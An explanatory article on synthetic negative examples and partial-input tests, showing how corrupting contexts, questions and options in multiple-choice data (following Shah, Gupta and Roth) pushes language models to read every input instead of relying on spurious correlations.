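# Synthetic negative examples that train language models to read all their inputs

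## Questions with several inputs, and why a model can skip some of them

Synthetic negatives are training examples that a program makes by altering examples people have already labelled. It takes a correct answer and its supporting material, removes or replaces one piece, and marks the result as wrong. Researchers use them because language models often ignore some of their inputs. Given a text, a question and a candidate answer, for example, a model can get most answers right from only one or two of these, but it fails when the answer depends on the input it ignored. *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?* (Shah, Gupta and Roth, 2020) sets out the method for multiple-choice question answering. Later work applies the same idea to systems that answer from documents and to reward models, which score responses so that other models can train on the scores.

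### The multiple-choice task

A multiple-choice example has three kinds of input: a context (the supporting text), a question, and an option (one candidate answer). Take an invented science question about bean plants:

> Context: Green plants turn pale when they get too little light. For two weeks a class kept one bean plant on a sunny windowsill, one on a desk and one on a shelf in weak light, and one in a dark cupboard.
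>
> Question: Which plant was palest at the end?
>
> Options: (A) the one on the windowsill; (B) the one on the desk; (C) the one on the shelf; (D) the one in the cupboard.

The answer is D. A triple consists of one context, one question and one option, so the bean question contains four triples. The triple with option D is labelled "right" and the other three are labelled "wrong". A negative is any training example whose answer is labelled as wrong, unsupported by the context, or worse than another answer, so those three triples are negatives.

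The model scores each triple and picks the option whose triple scores highest. Picking at random would be right one time in four, so the guess rate is 25%. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) has the same guess rate. It contains 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, and the four options of each question share one context, as in the bean question. *QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2019) contains 9,980 science questions with eight options each, so its guess rate is 12.5%. Each option in QASC has its own context, because a search engine retrieves it with a query that contains both the question and the option.

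For both datasets, Shah and colleagues started with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model already trained on a large body of general text, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on labelled questions. Ordinary accuracy is the share of right answers on unaltered test questions from the same source as the training questions. On RACE, the fine-tuned model's ordinary accuracy was 84.8%. But when they replaced every question with an empty string, the model still chose the right option 62.8% of the time, so ordinary accuracy doesn't show which inputs the model used.

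### Links between inputs and labels

Accuracy of that kind depends on spurious correlations. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) define these as prediction rules that work for most examples in a dataset but do not hold in general. They mainly study a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence that repeats the words of the first nearly always follows from it. After fine-tuning on this data, BERT, another pretrained language model, reached 84.5% accuracy on ordinary test examples and 62.5% on a test set where word overlap does not predict the answer.

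A pairwise correlation lets two of the inputs predict the label without the third. The bean question could easily lead to one, since "palest" and "cupboard" go together regardless of the context. A numerical example can keep only the cupboard and the windowsill as options and add a second question, "Which plant was greenest?", and a second context, in which the class put a bright lamp in the cupboard and a box over the plant on the windowsill. In this example, someone collects 100 questions, and most of the people who write them think of ordinary cupboards.

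| Context | Question | "Cupboard" | "Windowsill" | Questions collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cupboard, sunny windowsill | Palest? | right | wrong | 48 |
| Dark cupboard, sunny windowsill | Greenest? | wrong | right | 48 |
| Lit cupboard, covered windowsill | Palest? | wrong | right | 2 |
| Lit cupboard, covered windowsill | Greenest? | right | wrong | 2 |

With two options each, the 100 questions give 200 triples. The context, question and option together determine every label, but none of them helps alone, because half of the triples containing any given context, question or option are right. However, the rule "palest means cupboard, greenest means windowsill" gives the correct label for 192 of the 200 triples, or 96%, without using the context.

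Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed that in a sound test of language understanding, no single feature should change the probability of a label, which stays at one half when there are two labels. The bean data meet that standard but still leak the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, made the same point with four tiny reviews, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, yet a model can memorise the four word pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive.

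Gardner and colleagues also modelled how such links arise. Suppose a writer draws examples from an unbiased pool and, with probability r, discards each one that clashes with a habit of mind. Among the remaining examples, those with the feature have its favoured label with probability 1/(2 − r). The same formula applies to a pair of inputs, and the 96% in the table corresponds to r = 23/24, meaning that the writer discards 23 of every 24 lamp-lit cupboards. Collecting more questions from the same writer leaves the proportion at 96%.

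Real collections show the habit plainly. For an early dataset of questions about pictures, people wrote each question while looking at the picture, and they seldom asked about things that were not there. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, report that "yes" was the answer to 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock". The way a dataset gets its wrong options can create a link too. Khot and colleagues took many of theirs from the correct answers to other, dissimilar questions, so that the options alone would not give the answer away. One result is a question about what forms caverns with "Something with a head, thorax, and abdomen" among its options. Nobody needs a context to strike that one out. (They also used trained models to select the more tempting wrong options, and a simple model that matched questions to options got only 17.2%, not far above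 the guess rate.)

Some would dispute that the link between "palest" and "cupboard" is spurious, since most cupboards are dark. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that such links encode common sense, and that a reader without context should fall back on them. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, add that when recent models beat chance from the options alone, their written reasoning often shows an attempt to reconstruct the missing question, which is more than a superficial shortcut.

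Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw a distinction that resolves much of the disagreement. Some features are irrelevant to the label, such as the punctuation in a film review, and a good model should ignore them. Others are necessary but not sufficient, such as the word "not". A question and its option are of this second kind, and the error is to treat them as sufficient. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, concludes that almost every feature correlates with the label to some degree, so statistics alone are not enough to identify the harmful cases, and domain knowledge is needed. Shah and colleagues stipulate that their model should choose an answer only if the context supports it, though they grant that one could define the task to let a model use its own knowledge when the context is missing.

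### Why the third input goes unused

Fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy, which for each triple equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true label. A model that has no information about the label gives each one a probability of one half, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses only the question and the option does best on the bean data by giving 96% to the label its rule favours, for an average loss of 0.17. Using the question and the option therefore removes three quarters of the loss, and reading the context could remove only the remaining 0.17. If the writers had never thought of the lamp, the question and the option would be enough to remove all of the loss. A model that read the context and one that did not would then have the same loss, which is the only measure that training applies.

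Learning the pair first makes the full three-input rule harder to learn, because each triple pushes on the model in proportion to the model's error on it. At the start, the error is 0.5 on each of the 200 triples, for a total of 100, all of which can push the model towards the full rule. Once the model has learned the pair, the error drops to 0.04 on 192 triples and rises to 0.96 on the eight exceptions, for a total of about 15. Half of that comes from the exceptions, which a large network may simply memorise.

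Earlier work had named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it formally and proves that it occurs in a simplified two-feature case. In its demonstration, a small network sorted points in a plane into two classes. When a slight shift made horizontal position alone enough to separate the classes, the network stopped using vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not make the network use vertical position again.

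A model can rely on a shortcut instead of the context even when only the full set of inputs gets every label right. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) finds this in a linear model with one feature that fully determines the label and a shortcut that does not. The paper attributes the result to standard training's preference for large margins. Training pushes examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes, and a shortcut that agrees with most labels helps increase that distance.

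The preference can fade with training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with their class. The networks learned to use colour almost at once, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Smaller training batches weakened the reliance on colour. These are toy images, though, and fine-tuning a language model for a few passes over the data may not reach the later stage.

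### What a negative changes

The remedy, which Goyal and colleagues state most clearly, is to vary the answer while keeping the question fixed. If one question has different answers for two pictures, a model given only the question must get one of them wrong. Making "yes" and "no" equally common overall is not enough. Goyal and colleagues paid people to find, for each question, a similar picture with a different answer.

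Synthetic negatives do part of this job without people. Suppose we copy each of the 96 right triples from the first two rows of the bean data, replace the copy's context with one that does not support the option, and label the copy wrong. "Palest" with "cupboard" was right 48 times out of 50, and is now right 48 times out of 98. A model that judges each triple by question and option alone can label 66% of the enlarged data correctly, the same as if it answered "wrong" every time. Its lowest possible average loss has risen from 0.17 to 0.52, and it can get below 0.52 only by using the context.

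How much the model must do with the context depends on the replacement. If every new negative has an empty context, the model can just check whether there is any text and apply the old rule when there is. If the new context is about volcanoes, the model has to do slightly more and check the topic. It has to work out which plant stood in the dark only when the replacement is something like the lamp in the cupboard.

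Tu and colleagues give evidence that a small number of contrary examples can substantially affect accuracy. Their training set of 393,000 sentence pairs contained just 727 in which the second sentence used only words from the first but did not follow from it. When they removed the contrary examples with the most overlap, most models' accuracy fell towards chance on the test set designed to expose reliance on the overlap rule. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause this drop. The number of examples needed varies widely, however. Given about 12,000 training examples of each kind, models soon reached 100% on sentences built from a handful of templates, but struggled to reach 90% on pairs that differed by a subtle exchange of words.

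### "Unsupervised", and augmentation that keeps the label

Shah and colleagues call their procedure "unsupervised data augmentation". Data augmentation means making new training examples out of old ones. "Unsupervised" normally describes learning without labels, but here it means only that no person annotates the new negatives. The program still uses the original labels, because it must identify D as the right answer before it can turn D's triple into a negative. A rule then labels the new example, so no person has to judge that the cupboard option is wrong beside an empty context.

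The same phrase also names a quite different method. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) slightly alter unlabelled text and train the model to give the same prediction before and after. With 20 labelled film reviews and a large stock of unlabelled ones, they reached an error rate of 4.2%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which had used 25,000 labelled reviews. Their method requires that an altered example keep its true label. One way to do this is back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into French and back into English, usually producing a paraphrase.

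Training on paraphrases teaches a model which changes do not matter, but it does not weaken a pairwise correlation. Back-translating every bean question once doubles the counts in the table, from 48 to 96 and from 2 to 4, so the rule about cupboards is still 96% accurate. A synthetic negative teaches the model that a particular change does matter.

*FlipDA* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) directly compared the two kinds of augmentation, using 32 training examples per task and one handwritten variant of each example. On a standard entailment task, accuracy was 68.1% without variants, 67.6% with variants that kept the label, and 76.1% with variants that made a small edit to change it. Two other tasks showed similar gains from changing the label, and two showed none. The experiment was small, and the paper calls the handwritten edits subjective. It also measured ordinary accuracy, which synthetic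 negatives are not mainly meant to improve.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that edits turn "follows" into "does not follow" far more readily than the reverse. Careless changes to a text tend to destroy support and very seldom create it, so blanking or swapping an input produces negatives and not new right answers. But sometimes the support survives. For example, if the program happens to swap in a context about another class whose cupboard was also dark, option D is still right and the new label is wrong.

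The survey *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) states that whoever changes a label must know exactly how it changed. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the opposite error, keeping a label that should have changed. They tested a common tool that deletes, inserts and shuffles words on the assumption that the label stays correct. In one case, it deleted "rabies" from a report about rabies but kept the label indicating that the report confirmed a case. Training on the tool's output cut one model's accuracy on the entailment task from 82.0% to 77.4%. When they corrected the false labels and kept the altered texts, accuracy rose to 83.4%.

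## Testing which inputs a model ignores

Before retraining a model, a developer can check for this fault by altering the test questions and measuring how accuracy changes. Shah and colleagues based their alterations on three expectations. The monotonicity expectation is that accuracy should not fall when a wrong option becomes even less plausible. The sanity expectation is that a model should do badly when its input is plainly insufficient. The reading expectation is that a model should choose an answer only if the context supports it.

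### The three expectations applied to RoBERTa

The monotonicity test replaced one wrong option with the text of the question, and that option's context with ten copies of the question. In the bean example, option A would become "Which plant was palest at the end?", and its context would be that question repeated ten times. The right option and its context stayed the same. The sanity test blanked either the question or all the options, and the reading test blanked all the contexts.

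They used RACE, QASC and ARISTO. ARISTO is a collection of science questions from school tests, mostly with four options, and each option has its own retrieved context, as in QASC. The table gives RoBERTa's percentage accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Test questions | ARISTO | RACE | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| One wrong option replaced by the question | 25.4 | 45.8 | 7.9 |
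| No options | 46.8 | not possible | 50.2 |
| No question | 55.3 | 62.8 | 34.3 |
| No context | 63.8 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| Guess rate | about 25 | 25 | 12.5 |

Accuracy fell most strikingly on QASC, from 85.2% to 7.9%. RoBERTa scores each triple separately, so changing one wrong option can't affect the scores of the others. If an answer changed from right to wrong, the repeated question must have outscored the correct option. This happened for at least 77% of the questions. The model had apparently learned that an option is probably right if it and its context share many words with the question.

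The guess rate is the baseline for the rows with a missing input. Without the question, the model scored 34.3% on QASC, which is nearly three times the guess rate, though much lower than the 62.8% on RACE. On ARISTO it scored 55.3% without the question, keeping more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Blanking an input does not always remove its information. In ARISTO and QASC, each option's retrieved context still contains clues about the option after the option is blanked, and some of the 50.2% score on QASC may come from these clues. In RACE, all the options share one context, so blanking the options would leave four identical triples.

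### Earlier partial-input tests

These tests build on *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which studied SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone, using only its words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

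The clues came from the people who wrote the second sentences. To contradict a photo caption, they often added "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping. "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may also have contributed, since their example of a sentence that follows from the caption contained "animals" and "outdoors", and both words became signs that a sentence followed. The best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the pairs their classifier had labelled correctly and 72.7% on the rest.

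*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) tested five reading datasets by replacing the questions or the passages with random ones. In one dataset, a model reads 20 sentences of a children's book and fills in a word missing from the next. When the missing word was a verb, one model got 55.7% right without the story and 52.5% with it. Performance on SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of the passage, depended far more on both inputs. A score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and to 4.0 without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that researchers publish question-only and passage-only scores with every new dataset and every improved model, because a model that seems better at matching questions to passages may just be better at classifying passages.

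Both 2018 papers trained new models on the reduced inputs, which measures how well those inputs alone predict the label. Shah and colleagues instead blanked inputs to a model that had been trained on all of them. This tests the model itself, but its training included no empty questions. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the model's answers may therefore reflect the unfamiliar input as much as any tendency to ignore the question.

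A low score from a model that sees only part of the input can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, put a code word into each sentence of every SNLI pair so that the two words together gave the label and neither helped alone. A model that sees both sentences can then read off the label without understanding them, even though a model that sees only one has to guess. The paper also reports a milder case in the original data, where adding just the last noun of the first sentence to the second sentence raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although the noun looks useless to a person.

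The bean data have the same property, since no single input reveals the label. So on a task with three inputs, a tester should remove one input at a time and keep the other two, because testing each input alone would miss every pairwise correlation.

### Current language models

Most benchmarks for recent language models contain only questions and answer options, with no context, so the usual test removes the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the options, after a few worked examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was well above that of always picking the most common answer letter. The highest accuracy, 58.5%, was on a dataset where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the right answer.

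They also checked whether the models had memorised the tests. They showed each question with four copies of the correct answer, or with four blanks, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed. The models did little better than the baseline.

In a 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues repeated the choices-only test on twelve newer models. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where random guessing scores 25%. Having the models reason in writing before answering raised choices-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations. When three of the models tried to reconstruct the missing ARC question, their version matched the original for 83% of the questions they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

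Other correct answers relied on shallow cues. For a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options, correctly chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer without the question.

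Removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions shows how much models gain from them. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models did significantly better when they reasoned after seeing the options than when they wrote their own answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered 2,576 medical questions with and without the options. Removing the options lowered accuracy by 31.3 percentage points on average, and by roughly 24 to 40 points for individual models. These drops reflect more than shortcuts, because options rule out nearly every possible answer and so make a question easier even for a model that reads everything.

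### Deleting one needed example

*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) removes much less. It uses 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives examples in an unfamiliar language with English translations, 16 on average, which contain everything a solver needs to answer the translation questions that follow. A program finds words that appear in only one example and also in a question or its answer, then deletes the example whose loss affects the most questions. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"), which two questions require. The program found at least one example containing such a word in 46 of the 53 puzzles.

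The researchers told three models to use only the examples and to write "N/A" if the examples were insufficient. After the deletion, average scores fell from 42.5% to 40.6% for GPT-5.4, from 31.3% to 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 73.0% to 66.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Small drops are expected because most questions in a puzzle do not depend on the deleted example.

Excluding puzzles where a model had already abstained with every example present, GPT-5.4 never abstained after the deletion, Gemini abstained on two puzzles, and Claude abstained on eleven. But Claude also abstained on ten puzzles after a random example was deleted, so it was not responding specifically to the damage.

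Gemini separately judged whether each altered puzzle was still solvable. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. But 14 of the 21 were ties, and a puzzle's score includes the undamaged questions, so the model may have missed the damaged ones both times. Each model also attempted each version only once, so some of these results may be luck. Majmudar and Filatova do not claim to know where the correct answers came from. The models may have memorised published puzzles, or worked out a missing word from related forms in the remaining examples.

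### What success without an input proves

A model that can answer without an input may still use that input when it is present. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare such a model to a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaway clues. Without the context, the person has to rely on the clues, but with it they may learn to do the task properly.

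Researchers tested whether models ignore the first sentence of a pair by collecting pairs that a model could label from the second sentence alone, or that a simple word-counting model labelled correctly. They then rewrote each first sentence by hand so that the right label changed. In one pair, the second sentence says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original first sentence put her in a lush green field, and the new one puts her in the Sahara. A model that uses only the second sentence would keep the old label and be wrong. On 600 such examples, RoBERTa scored between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of label change, but 42% for the change from "neither" to "follows".

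This is good evidence that RoBERTa used the context on those datasets, but the finding does not hold for every dataset. Elazar and colleagues ran a larger, automatic version of the test. They replaced one input with the corresponding input from another random example and counted how often the prediction changed. On SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, fine-tuned models changed 98% to 99.5% of their predictions. On MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI, they changed only 47% to 82%. Models trained on partial inputs had done well on both datasets, so no one could have predicted the difference from those scores.

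Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed it either. As more worked examples from MultiNLI were added to the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose, but the share of its predictions that changed after a swap fell from 93% to 62%.

The reverse alteration is also possible. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, moves a suspected cue and leaves the error where it was. Any change in the judgement must then come from the cue.

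### Crossover tests and contrast sets

For multiple-choice questions, two tests avoid the objection by keeping every input in place. In *Combating Short Circuit Behavior in Natural Language Reasoning*, Huang, Ren and Zhu propose a crossover test, which replaces the false choice with the true choice from another question. They also use crossover to make training data. One of their questions begins "The man hurt his back", and the right continuation is that he stayed in bed for several days. After a crossover, the alternative might be "She had a great time". A person would find this easier than the original question, but a model can no longer tell the choices apart by wording typical of correct answers, because each choice is the correct answer to some question.

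The test used questions that each model had already answered correctly. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects with two choices per question, BERT still got 68.7% of these right, RoBERTa 78.0%, and XLNet, a similar model, 60.3%. Guessing would get 50%. On a dataset of story endings, the three models got 83% to 91% right.

Huang and colleagues also compared nine ways of detecting ignored premises, using 30 story questions and taking the majority verdict as the standard. Judging by their figures, the crossover test disagreed with the majority on seven or eight questions, depending on the model, while the choices-only test disagreed on 14 to 16, about the rate expected by chance. The sample is tiny and the majority may be wrong, but the comparison gives little support to choices-only accuracy as a measure of what a model does with the full question.

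Failing a crossover test is stronger evidence than passing one, because a model can often reject the answer to an unrelated question by its topic alone. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their swaps have the same weakness, since a model that only checks for shared words could score almost perfectly.

A contrast set keeps the wrong answer plausible. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built one from six existing common-sense datasets by finding pairs of questions where each question's right answer appears, in nearly the same words, among the other's wrong options. One question is about what some aerosols block to lower temperatures (the sun), and its partner is about what increases moisture (rain). Both questions get the same two choices, "the sun" and "rain", so a model that ignores the question can do no better than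 chance.

The search produced 820 questions without anyone writing new ones. Twelve language models ranked in almost the same order on these as on the original datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical order. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to choices-only shortcuts. However, the order would also stay the same if all twelve relied on the choices to a similar degree, so the result is better evidence about how the models compare than about how any one of them works.

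These pairs test whether a model uses the question. Testing whether it uses the context requires pairs with the same question and options but different contexts, such as a dark cupboard and a lamp-lit one.

### When a model may use its own knowledge

Shah and colleagues treat monotonicity and sanity as necessary for any multiple-choice model, but the reading expectation depends on how one defines the task. They adopt it, arguing that making a model rely on the supplied text better tests its language understanding and allows a fair comparison between models with different amounts of knowledge.

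Under a looser definition, some of the no-context scores don't indicate a fault. ARISTO consists of school science questions, and a model that gets 63.8% without the retrieved sentences may be using scientific knowledge from its training. That explanation is less convincing for the 49.1% on RACE, where many questions are about a particular passage. Shah and colleagues suspect patterns in the datasets more than knowledge, but accuracy alone can't show which is responsible.

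The prompt's instructions also affect how a result should be interpreted. In the 2025 choices-only tests, the prompt told models to use "any strategy necessary", so models that guessed were doing what the researchers had asked. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on ARC only from 52.9% to 48.5%. Majmudar and Filatova, by contrast, told their models to use only the examples, so a model that filled the gap from memory was disobeying its instructions.

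Testing with a blank context doesn't show whether a model falls back on its knowledge or never reads the context at all. If the bean context is missing, both kinds of model may answer "the one in the cupboard". Their answers differ only when the context contradicts what is usually true, for example by saying that the cupboard has a lamp in it. The choice of definition also affects training, because a negative example with a blank context teaches the model to reject a true answer whenever the text is missing. This is appropriate if the system must answer from its documents, but not if it may use what it knows.

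## The basic procedure for corrupting contexts, questions and options

Shah and colleagues make their negatives by altering training questions much as they altered test questions, and labeling every altered triple "wrong". They describe the procedure briefly in the main text of their paper and more exactly in an appendix, as pseudocode. The two descriptions disagree in places, so the steps below follow the appendix.

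### The steps

The program takes the triples of a question one at a time.

1. If the triple is right, the program leaves it alone with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2, it changes the label to "wrong" and picks one input to corrupt: the context, the option or the question, with equal chance.
2. If the triple is wrong, the program leaves it alone with probability 0.2. With probability 0.8, it keeps the label and picks the context or the option, with equal chance. It never changes the question of a wrong triple.
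3. The program blanks or swaps the input it has picked, again with equal chance.

To blank an input, the program replaces it with only a start-of-text marker. To swap an option, it uses a wrong option from the same question, and to swap a context, it uses one that belongs to such a wrong option. To swap a question, it uses another question from the training data. It corrupts at most one input of a triple at a time.

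All four options of the bean question share one context, so swapping contexts between them would change nothing. To show every corruption, suppose instead that the class kept a separate note on each plant, and that each note is the context for its own option, as the retrieved sentences are in QASC:

> Windowsill note: This plant stood in full sun.
>
> Desk note: This plant had daylight for most of the day.
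>
> Shelf note: This plant stood in weak light.
>
> Cupboard note: This plant stood in the dark, and green plants turn pale without light.

The right triple is the cupboard note, the question "Which plant was palest at the end?" and the option "the one in the cupboard". It has seven possible outcomes.

| Change | Context | Question | Option | Label | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cupboard note | Which plant was palest? | Cupboard | right | 80% |
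| Context blanked | (empty) | Which plant was palest? | Cupboard | wrong | 3.3% |
| Context swapped | Shelf note | Which plant was palest? | Cupboard | wrong | 3.3% |
| Option blanked | Cupboard note | Which plant was palest? | (empty) | wrong | 3.3% |
| Option swapped | Cupboard note | Which plant was palest? | Shelf | wrong | 3.3% |
| Question blanked | Cupboard note | (empty) | Cupboard | wrong | 3.3% |
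| Question swapped | Cupboard note | What do bees collect from flowers? | Cupboard | wrong | 3.3% |

A wrong triple, such as the one with the windowsill, has five equally likely outcomes.

| Change | Context | Question | Option | Label | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Windowsill note | Which plant was palest? | Windowsill | wrong | 20% |
| Context blanked | (empty) | Which plant was palest? | Windowsill | wrong | 20% |
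| Context swapped | Desk note | Which plant was palest? | Windowsill | wrong | 20% |
| Option blanked | Windowsill note | Which plant was palest? | (empty) | wrong | 20% |
| Option swapped | Windowsill note | Which plant was palest? | Desk | wrong | 20% |

The desk and shelf triples work the same way. The swap formula in the main text excludes only the right option as a source, so the windowsill triple could also draw its own note or option and stay unchanged. This is harmless because the label is "wrong" either way.

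### How much of the data changes

A four-option question starts with one right triple and three wrong ones. The program corrupts the right triple and labels it wrong one time in five, so each question ends up with an average of 0.8 triples labelled right and 3.2 labelled wrong. On average, the program alters 0.2 right triples and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 wrong ones, or 2.6 of the 4. For a QASC question, which has eight options, the averages are 0.8 labelled right, 7.2 labelled wrong and 5.8 altered.

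These rates are high enough that only about one question in 156 reaches the model with all four triples unchanged (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.64%). One question in five has no right answer left. Such questions are still usable because Shah and colleagues train the model to judge each triple separately rather than to pick the best of four options.

Only one in 13 of the altered triples has a new label, however. The other twelve were wrong to begin with.

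### What each corruption teaches

Negatives made by corrupting right triples do the most to counter pairwise correlations, because each one keeps two inputs that usually go with a right answer but is labelled "wrong". For example, corrupting the context while keeping the question and option discourages the model from choosing "cupboard" just because the question contains "palest".

Corrupting the question discourages a model from accepting an option just because the context seems to support it. Corrupting the option discourages it from relying on the question and context alone. Ignoring the option can work only when each option has its own context, so this shortcut can't arise in RACE. In the bean example, only the cupboard note mentions pale plants, so a model could pick the right triple without seeing any of the options.

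The purpose of the corrupted wrong triples is less obvious, because a model that relies on a shortcut will usually classify them as wrong anyway. Shah and colleagues give no reason for including them. One plausible reason is that without them, an empty context would appear in training only with right options. The model might then learn to respond to a missing context by lowering the scores of only the options that look right, when it should lower them all.

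### What blanks and swaps leave to detect

A blank is easy to spot because the model only has to notice the marker. Shah and colleagues use the same marker in their tests with missing inputs, so a model trained on blanks has already seen the alteration used in those tests.

After a swap, the context, question and options are all still ordinary text, so the model has to compare them. For a replacement such as the question about bees, it only needs to compare their topics.

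Swapped contexts in QASC are harder to detect. Khot and colleagues give the example question "What can trigger immune response?", whose right answer is "Transplanted organs". The answer combines two facts, that transplanted organs have antigens on their cells and that anything that triggers an immune response is called an antigen. One of the wrong options is "Pain". The search for its context used the whole question as well as the word "pain", so it probably also found sentences about immune responses. If the program gives that context to "Transplanted organs", the topic still fits. But the model may be able to detect the swap without following the argument about antigens, by checking whether the context mentions transplanted organs.

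That check would not be enough for unaltered wrong triples, whose contexts also come from a search for their own option, but few of these remain. For a four-option question, the program leaves on average 0.8 right triples and 0.6 wrong ones unaltered, so an unaltered triple is right 57% of the time, compared with 25% before corruption. An altered triple is never right. A model can therefore reduce its training error considerably just by detecting which triples the program has altered. In ordinary use, every triple is unaltered, so this skill does not help the model choose between the options.

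Swapped options have a different limitation. They always come from the wrong options of the same question, so a wrong option never becomes a right one. A model that has learned to recognise the typical wording of wrong answers can therefore keep relying on it. The crossover method of Huang and colleagues avoids this because its wrong options are right answers to other questions. Many of the wrong options in QASC are too, so swaps there partly avoid the problem.

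Huang and colleagues also make training examples by "mutation", which swaps two neighbouring words. In one version, they scramble only the right option and use the result as the wrong one, for example "Deb said yes Tim to 's marriage proposal". They argue that two options with the same words force the model to look at the premise (their term for the context). The argument is weak for this version, because a model can reject the scrambled option on grammar alone, and they rule out mutation as a test for ignored premises for that very reason. In the other version, they scramble both options, so grammar is less help in telling them apart.

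### The training schedule

Shah and colleagues alter the examples in place during training instead of adding negatives to the original data, so the number of triples in an epoch (one pass through the training data) stays the same. In the first section's calculation, by contrast, each negative was an extra copy, and the original correct triple stayed in the data.

The outline also allows the program to corrupt the data once, before training, and reuse the result. A fifth of the right triples would then have the label "wrong" in every epoch, and the model would never learn those answers. If the program instead makes a new random choice of triples to corrupt in each epoch, the chance that a right triple is corrupted in all of five epochs is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. The notes on training describe changes made "on the go", which suggests a new choice each epoch.

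Shah and colleagues trained the ordinary models for four epochs and the models with corrupted data for five. They don't explain the extra epoch, but it makes up for the right triples lost to corruption. Over five epochs, a right triple keeps its label 5 × 0.8 = 4 times on average, the same number as in ordinary training. A wrong triple appears unaltered only once on average, instead of four times.

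On RACE, the model trained on ordinary data for one epoch and then on corrupted data for four. On ARISTO and QASC, corruption applied from the start, but those models had already been fine-tuned on ordinary RACE data. Every model was therefore trained on normal multiple-choice questions before any corrupted ones. The paper does not explain the delay on RACE, but the reason may be that a model trained from the start on mostly corrupted triples could learn to answer "wrong" to everything.

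Altering the text takes almost no computing, so nearly all the added time comes from the extra epoch, which took four hours on RACE, 55 minutes on QASC and 40 minutes on ARISTO.

### Which triples get a new question

In the main text, Shah and colleagues change the question "for all options", so all four triples of an item would get the same blank or new question. In the appendix, they change it only for the right option. The appendix version changes a question in one item out of 15 per epoch, because the program corrupts a fifth of the right triples and picks the question for a third of those.

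The appendix version also produces fewer labelling errors. Suppose the program replaces "Which plant was palest?" with "Which plant was greenest?" for all four options. The windowsill triple is now right but is still labelled "wrong". It is a mislabelled negative, a corrupted example marked wrong although its answer is right. If only the cupboard triple gets the new question, a mislabelled negative can occur only when both questions have the same answer.

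The source of the new question also differs, from "another question from the training set" in the main text to the "previous question" in the appendix. This matters on RACE, where each passage has about 3.5 questions. If the program read the training data passage by passage, 71% of the questions would directly follow another question about the same passage. But training programs usually shuffle their data, in which case the previous question could be about any passage.

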